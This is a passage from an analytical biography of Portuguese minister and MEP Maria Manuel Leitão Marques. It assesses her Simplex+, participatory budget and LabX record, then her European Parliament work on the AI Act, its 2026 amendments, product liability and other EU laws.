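By early 2017 ministries had completed 54 of the 255 measures, or 21 per cent, but Leitão Marques gave an execution rate of 62 per cent. ECO News' *Simplex+ 2016 had an execution rate of 62%* shows that she included measures in their final phase and counted partial progress. She counted the new driving-licence procedure, for example, as 80 per cent done when two of its three stages were finished and the third was in testing. Counting partial progress is a reasonable way to track unfinished work, and ministries had until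 March 2018 to finish 42 of the measures. But her figure isn't comparable with the completion rate of over 80 per cent that she claimed for the first Simplex, which counted only finished measures.

Nova University in Lisbon estimated the effects of 13 of the 2016 measures on companies. Segurança Social's summary of the study, *DR Online in evidence in the study by Nova University*, reports that companies would save €624 million a year, public bodies would save 490,000 hours of work, and the economy would gain €1 billion. The summary does not show how these totals were calculated.

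Much of the benefit came from one measure, an interactive online version of the declaration of staff pay that employers must send to the social security system. It changed how the system handled declarations containing errors. Nova put the saving to companies at €259.8 million, 42 per cent of the total, and the saving to public bodies at 424,298 hours, or 87 per cent. Segurança Social, the social security administration, stated the companies' share as 61 per cent. One can get that figure only by dividing the measure's whole economic impact, €383.4 million, by the companies' savings from all 13 measures, and those two amounts measure different things. Because so much of the gain came from one measure, it would be a mistake to extrapolate the result to all 255.

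### The national participatory budget

In a participatory budget, residents propose projects and vote on which ones the government will pay for. Porto Alegre in Brazil held the first in 1989, and many Portuguese towns had copied it by the time Portugal held one with national money in 2017. The organisers of the national budget believed no other country had done this.

Leitão Marques campaigned for the participatory budget more than she designed it. The OECD's *Portugal Participatory Budget*, an entry in a catalogue of public-sector innovations, names the Secretary of State as the scheme's leader and says both women campaigned for it and joined the public meetings. The idea had been in the government's programme since 2015.

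The first edition of the participatory budget had €3 million, in eight shares of €375,000 for the five mainland regions, the Azores, Madeira and projects of national scope. Between January and April 2017, people brought ideas to 50 meetings. Officials then rejected those that were unworkable, too expensive, outside the state's powers or at odds with the government's programme. Falanga (2018), in *Como aumentar a escala dos orçamentos participativos?*, counts 973 proposals, of which 599 reached the ballot, while the OECD entry gives 1,015 initial ideas. People cast 78,815 votes online or by text message, and 38 projects won.

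For 2018 the government raised the budget to €5 million, opened the scheme to every area of policy and accepted proposals online. Votes rose by half to 119,703, according to Público's *Orçamentos participativos em expansão, com Portugal a liderar* (2018). Each person could cast one vote for a regional project and one for a national project, so between about 60,000 and 120,000 people took part, at most about 1 per cent of the population. A confectionery fair in a village near Águeda came first, with €250,000. "Portugal without bullfights" came second and "Bullfighting for all" third, and the state was committed to funding both.

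Falanga worried mainly about who wins such votes. The scheme relied on individuals to campaign for their own ideas, and the government gave them a publicity kit. That may be healthy competition in a village, but across a whole country it favours people who already belong to a network. The organisers published nothing on the age, income or background of participants, so nobody could check whether poorer residents had taken part.

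In Madeira, the maximum award of €300,000 soon went to a free workspace for young people. Its seven sponsors were prominent members of the local Socialist youth wing, and two were sons of the party's regional leader. A Social Democrat in the regional parliament accused the Socialists of scheming for their friends. Cristina Correia, the first signatory, answered that the idea was hers, that she had naturally discussed it with friends from the party, and that the public had voted for it. Even if her account is true, the case illustrates the problem Falanga had warned about. The proposal put to officials was two sentences long, and Correia told *Público* that she did not yet know how or where the project would happen.

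The other weakness was in carrying out the winning projects. Falanga found that the rules did not assign responsibility for this, except that the government held a public tender for the science projects. Abrantes, in *School participatory budgeting in every school of the country?*, likewise records high participation alongside doubts about whether the state could implement the winners. In a television interview of September 2018, listed in the OECD's *Portugal Participatory Budget* (2018), Leitão Marques said that work on the 2017 projects was under way. The first edition had allowed 24 months for them, so it was too early to judge. For 2019, a year with three elections, the government decided to skip new proposals and choose among the near-winners of earlier years.

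### LabX

She was more directly involved in the second experiment, LabX, which she presented on 12 October 2016. It was a laboratory where public bodies could test a new service on a small scale before introducing it, which she said would "limit the risk and cost of failure". Teixeira's case study for the European Commission, *LabX* (2020), confirms that she initiated the project and that its first staff worked directly with her office. LabX then moved to the Administrative Modernisation Agency, partly so that it would continue after she left office.

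LabX had a budget of €1 million over three years, more than half of it from the European Social Fund, and a team of five that included a sociologist and three designers. Public procurement rules made hiring them the hardest part of the process. For each project, the team watched and interviewed the people who used a service, worked out a new version with them and the officials concerned, and built a prototype to try on real users.

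The bereavement service, also a Simplex+ measure, shows how this worked. After a death, relatives had to visit the registry, the tax office, social security and often a bank, with little idea of what to bring or where to start. LabX mapped 83 such journeys and tested a single counter for ten working days at the registry institute. A pilot followed in Santo Tirso and a fuller one in Coimbra, where the service received 575 visits in its first three months. That figure indicates demand but doesn't measure how many trips the service saved people.

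The results for the state employment service's website look more impressive, but it's hard to say how much of the gain was due to LabX. According to LabX's *Making the Future Today* (2019), more than 1,000 requests a month for help with internship applications disappeared, which freed over 320 hours of staff time. But the employment service had launched an entirely new site, and LabX tested it and recommended improvements. Nobody compared the site with and without those changes.

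LabX also estimated that electronic invoicing would save the state €101,027,015 a year. The team compared the steps for handling paper and electronic invoices in four cases, and valued the time saved at average public-sector wages. The method resembles the Standard Cost Model that her office had tested a decade earlier, and has the same limits. The clerks stay on the payroll, so the state gets their time for other work rather than €101 million in cash. Four cases are also too few to justify a figure exact to the last euro.

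By October 2019 LabX had completed 11 projects against a target of 12, with three more under way, and had trained 311 public servants. It was limited mainly by its design, because it handed its solutions to the public bodies that had requested them, and those bodies decided whether to use them. Teixeira also reports that research took a month or two, after which the team could wait months for permission to buy what a prototype needed. His interviewees, mostly LabX staff and partners, thought the greatest result was a change of attitude among officials, which he admits is also the most abstract. LabX continued after Leitão Marques left office. EIPA's *LabX* later reported 25 completed projects, and Carapeto's *Redes de Partilha e Colaboração* records that in 2021 the laboratory became the agency's Centre for Innovation in the Public Sector.

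### Research on AI in public administration

Her ministry helped to start the research programme on data science and artificial intelligence in public administration, but the main funder was the Fundação para a Ciência e a Tecnologia (FCT), the state's research funding agency. FCT describes four pilot projects that her office and the science minister's office chose together, with €500,000 for 18 months. One analysed patterns in how antibiotics were prescribed.

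Alongside the pilots, the agency held an open competition in 2018 that funded 15 projects with nearly €4 million over three years. Leitão Marques was among the opening speakers when the winners presented their projects that October. Each project paired a research unit with a public body that held data, on subjects such as public transport, water management and health. One used city data to improve urban mobility. The stated aim was for officials to base decisions on evidence rather than intuition. The money paid for research that might inform public services, and a working service would have needed further investment. With later rounds, including one on COVID-19, the programme grew to 44 projects and €10 million, according to FCT's *Call AI 4 COVID-19 selected 12 projects*.

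### Three equality laws

Parliament passed three major equality laws during Leitão Marques's term, but she can't claim equal credit for all of them. Eduardo Cabrita was the minister responsible for equality when Law 62/2017, on company boards, was passed. She took over that responsibility when he changed ministries in October 2017.

The boards law required each sex to hold at least 33.3 per cent of board seats in state-owned companies from January 2018. Listed companies had to reach 20 per cent at the first board election after that date, and 33.3 per cent at the first after January 2020. An appointment that broke the rule in a state-owned company was void, while a listed company had time to correct it before facing a public reprimand and eventually a fine. The existing method of choosing directors had produced boards consisting overwhelmingly of men, which weakens the familiar objection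 that shareholders should pick directors on merit, without state involvement.

Law 38/2018 let adults change the sex and name on their civil records by declaration, where the previous law had required a medical diagnosis. The dispute was mainly about people aged 16 and 17, who could apply through their legal representatives. President Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa vetoed the first version in May 2018 and asked for a medical report for this age group. Parliament compromised by requiring a doctor or psychologist to confirm, without making a diagnosis, that the young person was able to decide and understood the decision.

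Law 60/2018, on equal pay, was closest to her earlier work. It required employers to have a transparent pay policy based on objective criteria. If official statistics showed a pay gap between men and women at a company, the labour inspectorate could require the company to explain the gap and correct any part it could not justify. This power covered companies with at least 250 workers for the first two years and at least 50 after that. The law added to the administrative burden, but the statistics came from reports on staff and pay that companies already filed every year, so the state did not ask for the same information twice. Its weakness was that the inspectorate's power did not extend to companies with fewer than 50 workers, which employ a great many people in Portugal.

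Leitão Marques left the government on 18 February 2019 to stand in the European Parliament election that May, and Mariana Vieira da Silva succeeded her. The equal pay law came into force three days later.

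## Member of the European Parliament and afterwards, 2019 to 2026

Leitão Marques won a seat in the European Parliament in May 2019 and sat with the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group, until July 2024. She was a vice-chair of the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), joined the Legal Affairs Committee in 2022, and was a substitute on a special committee on artificial intelligence. IMCO and Legal Affairs suited her background in economic law, since IMCO deals with product safety and consumer contracts, and Legal Affairs with civil liability.

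The European Commission proposes EU laws. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amend and adopt most of them. For each proposal, a parliamentary committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's position and leads the negotiation. Each of the other political groups can name a shadow rapporteur to follow the proposal and negotiate for the group. Other members can propose amendments and vote, but they have less say in the compromises.

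Parltrack, a website that collects Parliament's records, lists two reports by her, on forced labour and parenthood, in *2 Reports of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES*. Its *19 Shadow reports of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES* covers a wider range of subjects, some close to Simplex, such as a single electronic window for customs and the effect of digitalisation on administrative law. According to Parltrack's *3 Opinions of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES*, she also drafted IMCO's opinion on the Chips Act, a law to strengthen Europe's semiconductor industry. She was neither rapporteur nor shadow rapporteur for the AI Act.

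### What she proposed for the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices, imposes detailed requirements on high-risk uses such as recruitment, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Most other uses face few requirements. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. IMCO and the Civil Liberties Committee prepared Parliament's position together, and the Legal Affairs Committee gave an opinion.

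Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 353 amendments to the proposed AI Act under her name. The most ambitious was Amendment 502 in the Legal Affairs committee, which set principles for every AI system, from fairness and privacy to environmental sustainability. Developers and the organisations using their systems would have had to explain in a mandatory code of conduct how they applied the principles, then complete a "trustworthy AI technology assessment". Even a shop that used AI only to plan its stock would have had new paperwork, which is surprising from the former head of Simplex. Other amendments she signed would have eased the burden on small firms by giving them special guidance. The adopted Act contains no such general duty, but it mentions ethical principles in its preamble and encourages voluntary codes.

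Amendment 505, which required developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems) to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy" to use the systems properly and understand the risks, was more successful. Article 4 of the adopted Act follows it closely, including the phrase "technical knowledge, experience, education and training". The similarity does not show which of the amendment's supporters wrote the wording or secured its adoption.

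She also signed two proposed bans that became law in narrower form. Amendment 442 in the joint committees would have stopped the police from using AI to predict offending from profiles of people or places. The adopted ban covers only predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits, so the police may still use software that predicts where burglaries will happen. Amendment 518 would have banned systems that infer emotions from facial expressions, on the grounds that they had no scientific basis and were especially inaccurate for some groups. The Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. If the scientific objection is right, it applies equally at border posts and in offices, so the narrower ban is easier to defend as a protection for employees and pupils, who can hardly refuse.

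The figure of 353 amendments is a poor measure of her influence, because many were joint efforts. In the European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022), for example, three other S&D members, Ibán García Del Blanco, Tiemo Wölken and René Repasi, signed Amendment 310 with her. It added references to ethical principles, the environment and democracy to the opening recital, part of the preamble that explains a law. The same four members also signed Amendments 319 and 320. Each signatory gets full credit, so one amendment can add four to their combined total.

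A single idea could also require dozens of amendments. She supported replacing the advisory board proposed by the Commission with a European Agency for Data and Artificial Intelligence, which meant amending each article that mentioned the board. The adopted Act kept the board, so none of those amendments achieved its purpose. A count of amendments, like a count of Simplex measures, therefore doesn't show how much was achieved.

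Some of the texts she signed even conflicted. When the special committee prepared its own report on AI in 2021, she co-signed one rewrite of paragraph 104 that called for an EU agency and another that called for a board, both in the European Parliament's *Alterações 826* (2021). Members may sign rival versions to keep several compromises open, so a signature is weak evidence even of what a member prefers. Amendment totals are also a poor guide to power. Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the AI Act's two rapporteurs, led the negotiations with the Council and Leitão Marques did not, yet Parltrack's *Activities of Brando BENIFEI related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 254 amendments for Benifei, about a hundred fewer than for her. Parltrack gives Tudorache 361.

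### The speech of June 2023 and the amendments of 2026

Parliament debated its position on 13 June 2023, the day before the vote. Leitão Marques spoke near the end, in the "catch the eye" period for members not on the speakers' list. The European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023) records the speech in Portuguese. She began by saying that AI could help public services detect patterns of addiction in online gambling, predict how many patients would arrive at hospital emergency departments, prevent school failure, and improve the management of EU funds. She said all of these projects were under development in Portugal, where her own ministry had helped start a research programme on AI in public administration.

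She then gave as examples of harm an insurer who refuses a customer because of his neighbourhood and a smart toy that puts a child in danger. She praised the law for balancing innovation with risk prevention, and hoped it would be flexible enough to keep up with the technology for a long time.

The adopted Act covers only part of her insurance example. It classes AI as high-risk when insurers use it to assess people or set prices for life and health insurance. Home and car insurance are not on the list, although those are perhaps the types for which an insurer is most likely to consider the neighbourhood. A customer refused home insurance would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

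In the toy example, AI is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and if toy-safety law also requires an outside body to assess the toy. In March 2026 Parliament adopted a negotiating position that would have removed many products with built-in AI from the Act's direct scope. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, warned in *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026) that toys, smartwatches and medical devices could lose essential protection.

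The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulamento Omnibus Digital em matéria de IA* (2026), was more cautious. Under it, the AI Act continues to apply alongside a list of product laws, in which legislators had included toy safety in 2024. The Commission may limit particular requirements of the Act only where a product law already gives equivalent protection. The recitals on this power and on safety components do not mention toys.

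The new definition of a safety component may matter more for toys. Under the recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is designed only for convenience or to assist users. The maker of a talking doll could argue that its AI is there to entertain, even if the doll might give a child dangerous advice. Toy-safety law would still apply. The EU adopted a stricter version in 2025 that also covers risks to children's mental health, but manufacturers have until 2030 to comply.

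The 2026 amendments also weakened the AI literacy duty that Leitão Marques had helped to propose. The original article required employers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, whereas they must now take measures to support its development. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by the cost of compliance, especially for smaller companies. Leitão Marques had made a similar argument for Simplex.

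The amendments did add one protection, a ban on AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. With this ban, legislators responded to technology that had spread since 2024, as Leitão Marques had hoped they would be able to.

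The rules on high-risk AI were delayed for a different reason. Technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more expensive for companies. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act therefore had to be changed before its main requirements applied, mostly because the institutions were not ready.

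### Product liability and the parking car

Leitão Marques had a larger formal role in revising the EU's product liability rules, which dated from 1985. These rules make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. She was the S&D shadow rapporteur in the Legal Affairs Committee, and Repasi had the same job in IMCO.

She explained the change with the example of software that malfunctions while helping a driver to park. If it steered a new car into the owner's garage door, the 1985 rules required the owner to prove the damage, the defect in the software and the causal link between them. The damage would be easy to prove. To prove the defect and the causal link, the owner would need to know what the software did in the seconds before the crash, but the manufacturer has the code and much of the data. Leitão Marques argued that nobody could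 expect an average consumer to know as much as an IT specialist.

IMCO and Legal Affairs voted on Parliament's text in October 2023. In *New liability rules for defective products fit for digital age*, a statement from her own S&D Group, she said the driver would only have to prove that the software might have been defective and that it caused damage. The court would then presume both the defect and the causal link. Her summary is slightly circular, because the driver seems to have to prove causation before the court can presume it.

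Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which Parliament and the Council adopted in October 2024, is clearer and somewhat more demanding. An owner with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the defect or the causal link is still excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the software is complex, the owner must show that the disputed point is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. Records showing that the sensors had detected the door but the car kept moving might well be enough. "Likely" is a higher standard than the one in her description, which was only that a defect was possible.

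The directive covers injuries and private property, so the owner could claim for the garage door. But if the manufacturer built the software into the car, the owner has to claim for damage to the car itself under the guarantee or an insurance policy.

The parties also argued over which software to include. According to the S&D Group, the right resisted extending the rules to software sold on its own. The Socialists replied that it made no sense to compensate people harmed by a faulty smart fire alarm but not those harmed by a faulty computer program. The adopted directive covers both, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

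Industry groups objected that the presumptions nearly reversed the burden of proof. Nearly all modern software is complex, so a rule meant for difficult cases could become the norm, and manufacturers would face more speculative claims and higher insurance costs. The objection has some merit because judges must decide what counts as excessively difficult, and courts in different countries may disagree. But the owner still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer can much more easily find out what went wrong.

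The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover cars put on sale before then, even if the accident happens years later.

In 2022 the Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to claim compensation from people or companies whose fault in using or developing AI had caused harm. It could have helped the customer in her insurance example, because product liability covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal. Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads* describes IMCO as divided that month, and reports that Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative drafting its opinion, rejected the whole text. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal later that year, and such claims remain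 a matter for national law.

### Forced labour, parenthood and other laws

Leitão Marques was co-rapporteur with the Dutch liberal Samira Rafaela on a ban on products made with forced labour. National authorities investigate suspected forced labour inside the EU, and the Commission investigates cases outside it. If they establish that any part of a product was made with forced labour, companies may not sell the product in the EU or export it, and must withdraw it from the market. IMCO and the International Trade Committee approved Parliament's position in October 2023 by 66 votes to none, with 10 abstentions. Parliament's position would have required companies to prove that their supply chains for goods from high-risk regions and industries were free of forced labour. The Council did not accept this, and under the final regulation the authorities must prove forced labour in every case, which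 could be very hard in a country that refuses to let inspectors in. Parliament adopted the regulation in April 2024 by 555 votes to 6, with 45 abstentions, and it applies from December 2027.

Her other report, on parenthood, concerned families who move between EU countries. A child may have two legal mothers in Spain but only one in a country that does not recognise same-sex parents, which can affect inheritance, custody or the second mother's right to consent to medical treatment. Under the proposal, each country would recognise parenthood established in another, and parents could use an optional European Certificate of Parenthood to prove it. Countries would keep their own rules on who becomes a parent, and could refuse recognition only in exceptional cases on grounds of public policy. Parliament supported the proposal in December 2023 by 366 votes to 145, with 23 abstentions. Its opinion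 did not bind the Council, which must decide unanimously on family law and had not reached agreement when her term ended.

As S&D shadow rapporteur in IMCO, she also worked on the new directive on consumer credit, a subject she had researched at Coimbra. Directive (EU) 2023/2225 extends protection to loans below €200 and to many "buy now, pay later" offers. Lenders must check whether borrowers can afford to repay, and governments must make independent debt advice available. In 2000, she and Frade had suggested similar duties for lenders. The rules have applied since 20 November 2026.

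She had the same role on the political advertising regulation. Since October 2025, political advertisements in the EU have had to carry a label and show who paid for them. Online advertisers may use personal data to target voters only with their explicit consent, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as religion or ethnic origin. Google and Meta responded by ending paid political advertising in the EU. This removed a channel for manipulation, but also a cheap way for small parties to reach voters.

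Leitão Marques left Parliament in July 2024. She is an external member of the advisory committee of UNU-EGOV, a digital government research unit in Guimarães, Portugal, according to UNU.
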